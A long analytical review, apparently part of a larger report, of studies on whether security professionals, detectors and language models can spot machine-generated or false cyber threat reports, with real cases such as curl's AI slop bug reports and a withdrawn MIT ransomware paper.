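The professionals were better than the students at recognising genuine texts. Nine of the ten got more than half of them right, and eight wrongly flagged 23 or fewer of the 50. Pietrzak and colleagues attribute this to the professionals' familiarity with real reports. That may be true, but eight of the ten also judged at least half of the generated texts to be human-written, compared with seven of the eleven students. A greater readiness to judge any text human-written would raise scores on genuine texts and lower them on generated ones, so it seems to explain at least part of the professionals' advantage.

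These subgroup counts are rather unreliable, and the averages over all 21 readers are safer. The paper gives the number of participants who accepted more than half of the fakes as 14 in one place and 16 in another. The groups also had only ten and eleven people, so each person counts for about 10 per cent.

Readers tended to accept generated passages that had a personal voice or many technical terms and proper names, and to suspect passages with long lists. They rejected genuine passages that contained strange names or little technical detail. Like Ranade's participants, they judged by how a threat report usually sounds. A language model learns that sound in training, so it can imitate a report without having any facts. A genuine report may sound wrong because the attack involved odd names or left investigators with few details.

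### The UNSW study

The third experiment came from UNSW Sydney. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on security text because there was no public collection of fake threat intelligence for testing detection methods. They checked the quality of its output partly through crowdsourcing. The annotators could not distinguish generated from genuine texts, whether or not they had a computer science background.

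This fits the other two studies, but it adds little about professionals, because a computer science graduate may never have read a threat report. The lack of a difference between backgrounds is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because people with and without relevant training will score about the same on a task that nobody can do.

In all three studies, the people who ran the test had also built the generator, and the readers' failures counted as successes for the model. The UNSW study treats the annotators' failure as proof that its generation method works. This isn't improper, and all three teams were trying to help defenders, but it affects choices such as which fakes to include and how much of each text to show. A researcher who wanted to know how well professionals can spot fakes would probably have designed an easier test.

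### What "fake" meant

None of the studies quite measured whether readers believe false information. In Ranade's test, the label "fake" covered both machine authorship and false contents. According to The CyberWire article, the fakes in the test contained a wrong product, attack method or attacker, so those texts were mostly fake in both senses. But it's unclear from the result whether readers were judging authorship or accuracy. A participant who knew that APT41 was Chinese and one who disliked the prose would both have ticked "fake".

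The Kraków test asked security professionals to judge authorship. Pietrzak and colleagues describe the generated texts they chose as "not always factually correct", which suggests that some were correct, or close to it. The 57.3 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of falsehoods that professionals believe.

A better test would include true and false reports from both people and machines. Researchers could then see whether readers reacted to falsehood, to machine writing or to both.

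Neither Ranade's team nor Pietrzak's included false reports written by people, which seriously limits comparisons with the war. Professionals might have done just as badly with those. If so, the problem is that nobody can verify a few sentences just by reading them, whether a person or a language model wrote them. A model would still make forgery easier, but these experiments give no reason to think that machine-written fakes are more convincing than human ones.

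### Short texts, even odds and nothing at stake

The tests removed most of what a professional would normally use to judge a report, including who published it. Ranade's participants would surely have rejected fewer of the genuine articles if they had seen the name Krebs on Security at the top. A report's apparent source can also mislead, as it did with the papers in Major Martin's briefcase.

Cutting the texts short probably made both real and fake reports harder to identify. A passage from the middle of a real report can look strange on its own because it refers to names that the missing pages explained. This may be why readers rejected some of the genuine texts for odd names or thin detail. A short fake has little room for contradictions. Small models tend to lose coherence over several pages, but two or three sentences are too short to show this.

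The selection of the best fakes in Kraków is easier to defend, because somebody who wanted to deceive threat hunters would also pick the best examples. Montagu's team threw away several drafts of Nye's letter before they had one they liked. The selection is unfair, though, as a test of how well people can spot typical machine-written text. Pietrzak and colleagues admit that much of their model's output was of low quality, and readers would presumably have caught more fakes in a random sample.

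Half of the texts in both tests were fakes, which is surely a far higher share than professionals meet at work. Suppose that 10 of the next 1,000 reports are fabricated. A reader who behaves like Ranade's participants would catch 2 of the 10 and reject about 260 of the 990 genuine reports. If readers can't tell the two apart and forgeries are rare, they do better by believing everything, so leaning towards "true" is a sensible habit even though it counted against participants in the experiment.

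The participants also had nothing at stake, since no network was in danger and no manager would ask why they had ignored a warning. They probably did worse than they would at work, where real consequences might make them read more carefully. But they also knew that some of the texts were fakes, which a threat hunter going through the morning's reports has little reason to suspect, and this may have helped them catch more. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

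### The ban on looking things up

A professional could reasonably object that the 2021 test was unfair because real threat hunters can look things up. *CyberThreat-Eval* states that a language model's internal knowledge is not enough to verify technical details, and that accurate checking typically needs an outside database such as VirusTotal, which collects information on suspicious files.

The point also applies to human memory. In one example, a model reported the identifier of a source code change as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits that look alike, so even an expert would have to look up the string to catch the error. In another example, a model gave the right reference number from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but the wrong name for the method. Few people know the catalogue by heart, but anyone can open it and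 see the mistake.

The 2021 test would also have been almost trivial for anyone who looked things up. The genuine texts came from published sources, so a participant could have pasted a sentence into a search engine and found the original. Pietrzak and colleagues do not mention a ban on searching, but judging by the scores, few participants probably searched.

The usual reply is that a test of quick judgement is realistic because threat hunters have too much to read and must decide quickly. *CyberThreat-Eval* gives this some support. It describes the analyst's usual work as triage (deciding which items deserve attention), then deep search, then drafting a report. A test without lookup resembles the triage stage.

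The evidence for time pressure is thin, though. *CyberThreat-Eval* describes the order of the work, not how long analysts spend on each item. In The CyberWire article, Ranade guesses roughly that one analyst might research ten items a day, to show how much more a machine could read. That gives the analyst about three-quarters of an hour per item, which is plenty of time to check a version number. Analysts presumably skim many more items than they research. It would be worth measuring how many they skim and how often they act on one without checking it.

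Even if triage is as hurried as people say, the tests suggest that rejecting genuine reports would probably do more harm than accepting fakes, which was the researchers' worry. An analyst who accepts a fake at triage goes on to investigate it, and will often expose it after losing some time. If the analyst rejects a genuine report, no later stage will correct the mistake. Ranade's professionals rejected 26 per cent of the genuine texts and Pietrzak's readers rejected 43 per cent, though people may not triage reports the way they judged texts in the tests.

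Fake reports would do more damage if nobody checked them after triage, for example if a busy team copied them straight into its defences. They would also do more damage if they described a new flaw, because readers would have no earlier reports to check them against, whereas an invented claim about SolarWinds can be checked against many articles. The experiments could not test the effect of novelty because their genuine texts were already public.

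### Weak generators and the lack of a newer test

Both models with published reader scores are far weaker than those available in late 2026. Ranade and colleagues used the smallest public version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Pietrzak and colleagues used a compressed version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Anybody can now use much better models without having to train them.

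No study of professionals seems to have appeared since Pietrzak's in December 2025. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 review of 74 studies, lists evaluation by human analysts among the things the field largely lacks.

On short extracts without lookup, professionals could hardly do worse against a current model, because they were already guessing. Pietrzak and colleagues report that their model, TinyLlama, predicted its test texts much better than Ranade's GPT-2 had, with a perplexity of 10.78 against 35.9 (lower is better). The two scores aren't directly comparable, since the models were tested on different texts and divide words differently. TinyLlama is still the better model, yet readers' discrimination was about zero with both. To push it well below zero, someone would have to tailor the generated text to what a particular reader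 already expects, as the British tailored their deception to Hitler's expectations.

A better model would matter more outside these conditions. It would make fewer of the mistakes that an attentive expert could have caught in 2021, such as attributing the SolarWinds attack to an unrelated part of Windows. More of what it wrote would also be true, unless somebody told it to lie, so the fact that a report was machine-written would be even weaker evidence that it was false than it was in these tests. It could also write a report of many pages, with a consistent story and plausible evidence throughout. Neither Ranade's nor Pietrzak's team gave professionals a report like that.

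## Tests of detection software, practised readers and source checks

The security students and professionals in Kraków did about as well as random guessing on 100 short texts. Pietrzak and colleagues gave the same texts to four general-purpose language models and a detector they had trained themselves, and four of the five did clearly better.

The texts therefore contained clues that people don't learn to notice from a career in security, though those who work with machine-written prose every day do seem to notice such clues. The clues only show who wrote a text, while a defender mostly needs to know whether it is true, which usually means looking outside the text.

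### Five machine readers on the same 100 texts

| | Generated texts caught | Genuine texts flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 52% | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 | 20 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 66% | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 85% | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 87% | 2.2 | −0.23 |
| Purpose-built detector | 50 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 84% | 2.8 | −0.94 |

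The last two columns use the small-sample correction described earlier.

GPT-4o did about as poorly as people, so testing it alone would have understated what software can do. Llama 4, like the invented reader Ben, rarely called anything fabricated. The two-point gap between Claude and Gemini is too small to mean much on 100 texts, though Claude missed more fakes and Gemini flagged more genuine texts.

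Llama 4 is in the same family as TinyLlama, which wrote the fakes, but this gave it no obvious advantage. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as both writers and judges, and found that models did not consistently recognise their own output better than other models' output.

The purpose-built detector has the highest d′, but this is the least trustworthy number in the table. The detector missed nothing, so its d′ depends heavily on the correction, and the researchers had adjusted it partly to suit these texts.

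### Why 98.5 per cent fell to 84

Pietrzak and colleagues report that their detector was 98.5 per cent accurate on nearly 2,000 texts they had held back from training. It wrongly flagged 13 genuine texts and missed 16 generated ones. The test was easy because these texts came from the same generator as the training data and were prepared in the same way.

Accuracy fell to 88.5 per cent on output from TinyLlama before its security training. The detector missed 19 per cent of the generated texts but flagged only 3 per cent of the genuine ones. It was 84 per cent accurate on the 100 texts that people judged, and all its errors on those were false alarms.

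The detector's history explains much of the drop. It began as a single classifier of 67 million parameters, which labelled all 100 texts as generated. Pietrzak and colleagues attributed this to the texts being shorter than those in its training data. They trained a second, much smaller classifier for short texts, then chose the length at which to switch between the two partly by testing on the same 100 texts, so the 84 per cent probably slightly overstates the detector's performance.

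*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) explains that a detector with a high benchmark score may be separating human-written from machine-written texts in that dataset by topic, length or how the texts were collected. For example, a classifier that labels every short text as machine-written has evidently learned something other than authorship.

Pietrzak and colleagues also blame the quality of the fakes, since they had picked the most realistic ones. That can only be part of the explanation, because the detector caught all 50 fakes and its mistakes were on genuine texts, which apparently looked too much like the fakes. The researchers sensibly suggest raising the threshold for flagging a text, but their figures don't show how many fakes the detector would then miss.

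### Ten forgeries in a thousand reports

A flag means much less when forgeries are rare. If b is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 reports are forgeries, so b is 0.01. If the detector performed as it did on the 100 texts, it would flag all 10 forgeries and 32 per cent of the 990 genuine reports, or about 317. Only 10 of its 327 flags, about 3 per cent, would be right.

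| Error rates taken from | Forgeries flagged | Genuine reports flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own test set | 10 | 13 | 43% |
| Output of TinyLlama before security training | 8 | 34 | 19% |
| The 100 texts that people judged | 10 | 317 | 3% |

Even at 98.5 per cent accuracy, more than half of the flags would be false alarms. That share depends far more on F, the rate at which the detector flags genuine reports, than on how many fakes it catches, because genuine reports greatly outnumber fakes.

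### Newer judges, and what they judge

The Kraków results for language models are already out of date. Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models as judges on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 generated ones, mostly of 150 to 300 words. Judges from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52 per cent of the time and missed more than 80 per cent of the machine-written texts. The next generation, which included GPT-4o, was right about 61 per cent of the time but wrongly flagged 36.5 per cent of the human texts as machine-written. Models from 2026 were right about 94 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of the human texts. They did worst on text from other 2026 models, missing 13.4 per cent of it.

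*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower error rates on 36,427 documents from public test collections. Gemini 4 Carbon, a current Google model, caught 97 per cent of the fully machine-written texts and flagged 1 of 9,687 human texts in English. The commercial detector Pangram did equally well. At those rates, a detector would correctly flag about ten of the 1,000 reports and usually raise no false alarms. The false-alarm rate was higher on recent news, where Gemini flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 articles that Pangram classified as human, though some of those articles may have been machine-written.

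These collections contained texts such as essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, but no threat reports, and the average document was about 750 words long. Shorter texts may still be difficult. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (Leinonen and Denny, 2026) found that models did well on longer student writing but poorly on short answers, where they often rated their own output as more human than the students' work.

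Open models also lag behind. Desai and colleagues found that one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mistook about 14 per cent of fully human texts for machine writing. This weakness matters because a security team could run an open model on its own machines, and practitioners surveyed by Vasan and colleagues worried that using AI might compromise the privacy of their data.

A more serious difficulty is that machines are starting to write honest reports too. Suppose a detector always identifies authorship correctly and a machine wrote all ten forgeries. If people wrote all the honest reports, the detector would flag only the forgeries. In the same survey, however, 3 of 18 practitioners already used language models to turn attack data into threat intelligence. If models drafted the same share of honest reports, the detector would flag 165 of them, and fewer than 6 per cent of its flags would be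 forgeries. If models drafted a third, the figure would be about 3 per cent, no better than the Kraków detector's, even though that detector makes mistakes.

The meaning of "machine-written" is also increasingly unclear. One collection that Desai and colleagues used counts any human text that a model has edited as machine-written, even though the lightest edits changed a median of 2 per cent of the words. Pangram's makers require heavier editing. Without an agreed threshold, people can't count detection errors properly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent of a set of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and its rival GPTZero flagged 8.9 per cent, but nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong, because some of the researchers may have used AI.

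Desai and colleagues asked AI models who had come up with a text's ideas, separately from who had written its prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas correctly 97 per cent of the time. It nearly always recognised human ideas in machine-written prose, which could protect an honest analyst from false suspicion after investigating an attack and letting a model write it up.

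Unfortunately, it would also let through the forger who matters most. If somebody invents an attack and tells a model to describe it, the false report has the same origin as the honest analyst's, because a person supplied the idea and a model wrote the text.

### Readers who work with machine writing

People can learn to recognise machine prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had five freelancers judge 60 complete articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half under the same headlines. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did about as well as chance. The fifth, who edited model output every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with habits similar to the fifth freelancer's, and they also did well.

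The four unpractised readers caught 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but also flagged 52 per cent of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. The five practised readers caught 93 per cent and flagged only 3 per cent of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. Nobody had trained the practised readers or told them which answers were right. The unpractised readers were nearly as confident as the practised ones, with average ratings of 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 respectively.

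The practised readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles. One set used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another used paraphrased text. The last two used o1-pro, a newer model from OpenAI. For the final set, o1-pro was instructed to avoid the clues the readers had said they looked for. Across all five sets, the majority vote of the five readers was right on 299 of 300 articles. In the final set, the majority identified every machine-written article, while GPTZero detected 47 per cent and GPT-4o, asked simply to judge, detected 7 per cent.

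Individual readers were less dependable. One caught only 17 per cent of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones, mainly because this reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the Claude set as machine-written. A security team that relied on one practised colleague could repeat that person's mistakes without knowing it.

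Practice may not be the whole explanation. Russell and colleagues selected the later readers for their similarity to someone who had already done well, and people who edit for a living may read more carefully. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that practice itself helps. They randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to two groups. Each person saw 17 pairs of short passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. Those who were told the right answer after each pair averaged 65 per cent correct and improved as they went along. Those who were not told averaged 55 per cent and were least accurate when they felt most certain.

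A score of 65 per cent on side-by-side pairs is equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5, far below that of Russell's practised readers. The passages were about 100 words long, and 17 pairs are not much practice. How often people used AI made no difference in the Czech study. This suggests that using a chatbot a lot is not enough, which is consistent with the findings of Russell and colleagues, whose good readers used models specifically for writing.

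Some newer studies are more pessimistic. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people and found no sign that they could tell machine-written items from human ones. But about 98 per cent of the items were machine-written, which leaves perhaps 50 judgements of human text, far too few for a good comparison. Russell's results also suggest that an average over the general public would not show the few people who are good at spotting machine-written text.

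Loth and colleagues did find that accuracy fell after about 30 items, so tiredness may also have hurt the Kraków readers, who judged 100.

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites earlier work in which readers correctly identified 67 per cent of human texts but as few as 32 per cent of machine-written ones. These readers called about a third of the texts of either kind machine-written, so they could barely tell the two apart (their d′ was close to zero). In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters did much better with online survey answers. Of the respondents they suspected of using a language model, 80 per cent had also failed other checks. The researchers attribute this mostly to respondents making no effort to hide their use of a model, and they expect the method to stop working.

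Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help readers much in spotting machine-written text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers of human-computer interaction research couldn't reliably tell who had written abstracts in their own field. That fits the results for security professionals. Nobody seems to have tested security professionals who also edit machine prose every day, and they might not match Russell's readers. Those readers relied on stock phrases, bland endings and quotations that all sounded alike, but a real threat report is often dry and formulaic and may quote nobody.

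### Grading the source and the content separately

Intelligence services have long graded reports by a method that doesn't depend on how the text reads. The Admiralty system, which NATO countries use and many threat intelligence teams have adopted, gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (seems improbable), with 6 for information nobody can judge.

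Grading the source and the report separately is useful because good sources can pass on false reports and unknown sources can pass on true ones. Garbo's German handlers would have given him a high letter grade, while Fritz Kolbe, whose cables were genuine, began with an F.

The system depends on accurate grading. A grade of 1 should require independent confirmation, but the scripted British cables about Major Martin's briefcase would have looked like independent confirmation. People also tend to give the source and the information matching grades, such as B2 or C3, and then the second grade adds nothing. No test seems to have measured whether grading helps people catch more fabricated threat reports, so the case for the system rests on its logic and long use.

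Threat databases automate part of this. AbuseIPDB scores network addresses based on complaints about them, and VirusTotal collects verdicts on files, addresses and websites from many security tools and users. Both are quick to consult and cover an enormous number of items. But they record an address's past and don't test a report's claims about it. An attacker's newly rented server has no bad record, and a forger could file complaints against a harmless one.

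Loth and colleagues recommend, but did not test, cryptographic provenance instead, in which software attaches a signed history to a text or image when somebody creates it. A valid signature would show that a report came from the company named on it and that nobody had altered it since. That would stop a stranger from impersonating a respected security firm, but it wouldn't show that the report was true. General Nye's letter would have passed this check because Nye really did write it.

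### Checking the indicators

A claim about malicious software is unusually easy to check if the reader has the software. An analyst can compute the file's fingerprint, run the file in a sandbox (an isolated system for watching what a program does) and see whether it contacts the server named in the report. If it does, the analyst has evidence for the claim that depends little on how well the report is written.

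Vasan and colleagues built the answer key for their tests of language models in a similar way. They ran 49 malware samples in a security vendor's sandbox and replayed five real attacks on a controlled network. Two analysts then labelled the evidence separately and discussed their disagreements. The answer key was reliable, but it took a lot of work for 54 cases.

Most readers of threat reports can't do this, because organisations almost never release the evidence behind them. They have good reason to be careful, since 17 of the 18 practitioners in the survey said that keeping sensitive information out of what they share was a challenge. But a victim that removes its own details and keeps its logs private also withholds much of what a stranger would need to check the report.

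The reader can still search their own logs for the reported addresses and fingerprints. A match is good evidence that the indicator is real, but weaker evidence for the rest of the report, because a forger can copy real indicators into a false story. None of these studies measured how many forged reports a sandbox or a log search would expose.

### VeraCTI

In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris present VeraCTI, a system that combines several of these checks. They built it on the principle that all information is false until proven true, and tested it on false reports.

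VeraCTI uses a language model to pick out up to ten key statements from a report and searches the web for each one. The model compares the report with each article found and scores how well they match. VeraCTI also extracts the report's indicators and looks them up in outside databases, including VirusTotal, AbuseIPDB and the US government's register of software flaws. If the report came as a web link, VeraCTI also checks the site's reputation. Finally, the model weighs the source, the outside support, the indicators and the report's internal consistency, and estimates how likely the report is to be false or misleading.

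Janku and colleagues tested it on 150 reports. Fifty were authentic, 50 were invented by GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, and 50 were authentic reports in which the researchers had changed important details by hand.

| | Correctly identified | Correct when VeraCTI gave this label |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic reports | 88% | 92% |
| Wholly generated reports | 96% | 94% |
| Altered reports | 78% | 81% |

From these figures, VeraCTI seems to have passed only about 4 of the 100 false reports as authentic. Most of its other mistakes with false reports were less serious, because it still detected that something was wrong.

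It is unclear how much of this success came from the database lookups, because Janku and colleagues give no separate result for each check and did not run the same language model without its databases. The model may have recognised some of the generated reports from their style, as Gemini did with most of the fakes in Kraków. The altered reports are better evidence that the lookups help. People had written most of the text and made the changes, so style offered little help, yet VeraCTI still identified 39 of the 50.

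The test was small, and its generated reports were probably easier to expose than a careful forger's would be. Many described threats that did not exist, so a web search would find nothing to support them. The ones VeraCTI missed tended to include real incidents and facts that it could confirm. Someone trying to fool it would include such details deliberately, and might also publish a few supporting articles for it to find.

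Its approach is still the most promising of those with published results, because it at least checks whether the claims are true. It can correctly pass a machine-drafted report of a real attack and fail a false report written by a person.

### What it costs to be too suspicious

VeraCTI wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the authentic reports. At that rate, it would raise about 119 false alarms among 990 genuine reports while catching nine or ten forgeries, so roughly 7 per cent of its alarms would be correct, which is better than the Kraków detector's 3 per cent.

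VeraCTI tended to reject authentic reports that contained few indicators or described new threats that other sources hadn't covered yet. The first warning of a new attack often has these features. A team that discards whatever it can't confirm will therefore do worst with the reports that could help it most, much as wartime officers sometimes threw away true papers because nothing else supported them.

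Tools that judge style make a different mistake, which is to flag honest people whose writing looks suspicious. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 per cent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After an AI system had revised the essays, the figure fell to 12 per cent. Those detectors are old, but the problem remains. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared academic texts before and after professional language editing, and the editing changed the scores of 7 of 13 detectors by enough to matter, although each text's author was the same. This matters for threat reports because many security researchers write them in a second language.

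False alarms also take time to investigate. Priyanka Ranade guessed that one analyst could handle ten items a day. At that rate, an analyst would need more than six working weeks to investigate the Kraków detector's 327 flags and find ten forgeries.

The team could save that time by deleting everything the detector flagged, but this makes sense only if believing one forgery does about 32 times as much harm as losing one genuine report. That might be true of a feed that blocks network addresses automatically, where a false entry could cut off a hospital's supplier, but it is much less likely for a report that an analyst was going to check anyway.

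## False and mistaken threat information in actual use

Outside the laboratory, carelessness has caused the best-documented damage from machine-written reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used software tool, spent much of 2025 disproving reports of nonexistent flaws, often sent by people who wanted a reward or thought they were helping. Others have deliberately planted false material for defenders, and language models have misread genuine threat reports.

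A reporter's intent affects which remedies work. Removing the reward may stop careless reporters, but a forger will adapt to a new check.

### Invented researchers, altered files and a false clue

In January 2021 Google reported that hackers backed by the North Korean government had been posing as security researchers (Weidemann, 2021, *New campaign targeting security researchers*). They had set up a research blog and several Twitter accounts that promoted one another's posts. The blog analysed software flaws that were already public, and some genuine researchers wrote guest posts for it without knowing who ran it, so much of its content may have been accurate.

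After making contact, the invented researchers proposed working together on a flaw and sent their targets a project file with malware hidden in it. Several other people visited the blog and their computers became infected, even though they were running up-to-date Windows and Chrome.

Ranade and colleagues cite this campaign as an attempt to divert researchers from credible threat intelligence, but according to Google, its aim was to get into the researchers' computers. The articles were bait, and they worked whether or not readers believed anything false about a threat.

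The hackers made at least one false technical claim, in a video that seemed to show a working attack on Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. YouTube commenters noticed it was faked, and the hackers used a second account to insist it was "not a fake video". Checking the articles for errors would have given much less protection, because the main lie was about who had written them. In 2023 Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* reported a new campaign, probably by the same people.

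The altered files on VirusTotal misled software directly. Somebody uploaded many altered versions of a sample from one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ranade and colleagues report that security systems that drew on VirusTotal's data then classified the altered files as that ransomware. According to MITRE's record of the case, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of the family. Many samples had arrived within a short time, they all had the same creation time, and some did not run. The uploader's identity and motive are unknown, so this may have been an experiment rather than an attack.

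In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which matched software from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the record did not fit the rest of the code, which was built with newer tools. Somebody had copied the record to implicate North Korea. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

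None of these incidents is a confirmed case of what Ranade and colleagues feared, a machine-written threat report planted to mislead defenders. Google's post does not suggest that a language model wrote the blog, and the other two cases involved program files. But this is poor evidence that nobody has planted such a report, since forgeries can easily go unreported whether or not they succeed.

### Machine-written flaw reports at curl

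Curl is software that transfers data over the internet, and its maintainers estimate that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, still leads its development. From April 2019 the project paid outsiders who reported security flaws through a platform called HackerOne. These reports are narrower than most threat reports because they claim only that a flaw exists, not that anyone has used it, but the maintainers still have to decide whether to believe them.

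Junk reports used to be easy to discard. Language models made them look better, and Stenberg complained in January 2024 that they therefore took longer to reject. One report, from late December 2023, described a flaw in curl's code for WebSocket, a type of internet connection. It was in good English, proposed a fix and came from a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times within nineteen minutes and could not find the flaw. He asked the reporter where it was, got a series of invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon.

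In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20 per cent of that year's reports were obvious machine-written junk, or "AI slop". Only about 5 per cent had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Many of the others were also poor, and he often suspected less obvious use of AI in them.

Three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours per person, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. One report in twenty was genuine, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed. The upper figure is probably much too high, since only some reports took that long. But some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could use up all of that time.

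The project tried several remedies before it stopped paying. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that Stenberg added a form asking people whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours. According to ITPro, some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped offering rewards on 31 January, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. HackerOne's figures showed no similar surge at comparable projects such as Ruby and Node, so curl's trouble in 2025 was worse than at most such projects.

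A ban on AI would have been a mistake, even if the team could have enforced it. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 13 December 2025 that two of the week's six reports were clearly slop, but that people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, which collects coverage of the decision, mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections.

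The junk reports then largely disappeared. In April 2026, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now showed signs of AI use.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty's start to January 2024 | 415 in total | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

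Ending the rewards probably removed some of the junk, but it doesn't easily explain why the number of good reports rose. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects said they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools are the most likely cause.

A detector of machine authorship would be of little use in this inbox because it would flag almost everything, including nearly all the real vulnerabilities. Unlike most readers of threat reports, the maintainers can open the code and check whether the flaw is there.

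Checking reports takes time even when they are good. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that the project had never been in this situation. He was spending almost all his time verifying claims, writing fixes and preparing public warnings, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

The team therefore accepted no vulnerability reports, true or false, in July. Stenberg thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while and that the risk was small, though he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. In October the project announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in one release. One was high severity, the first since 2023, so the team brought the release forward by a few weeks.

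### A ransomware figure that experts rejected

Expert readers exposed one prominent mistaken report in 2025, but only about six months after it appeared. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, claimed that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The researchers had linked 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks to groups that used AI.

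The paper lists eight such groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. It therefore counted every attack by these groups as AI-driven, without showing that each one involved AI.

The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. The paper cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta. None of the CISA advisories it cites mentions AI, as Gooding pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (2025). Those four groups account for 1,707 of the attacks, and without them the share falls from 81 per cent to 20. The paper's source for Akira, which accounts for another 314 attacks, is a web page warning that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covered.

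Some readers accepted the figure. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published on a security news site in September, that the figure was not theoretical and came from comprehensive, real-world data.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in October. He argued, in remarks quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that companies investigating attacks mostly see intruders using stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. It promised a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

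There is no sign that a machine wrote the paper or that its authors meant to deceive anyone. It came from a respected university, so checking its provenance would not have exposed the problem. Beaumont compared the claim with what he knew from real incidents, and anyone could have looked up the advisories.

In the experiments, professionals could not tell generated extracts from genuine ones. This case is more encouraging because it shows that professionals can catch serious errors when they have a full document, its references and time to argue about it. But one case does not show how often they do, and nobody knows how many people believed the figure before October.

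### Errors in reading genuine reports

Companies want language models to read threat reports because there are too many for people to handle. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 genuine reports that averaged about 3,000 words. Earlier tests had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. The models had to extract four kinds of detail from each report.

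| Detail | Share of the models' answers that were right | Share of the correct details that the models found |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and starting date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software flaws the attackers used | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| How the attackers got in | 53–68% | 74–83% |

Suppose a set of reports describes attacks using 100 software flaws. At Gemini's rates, the model would list about 130 flaws, of which 90 would be right and 40 wrong, and it would miss the other 10.

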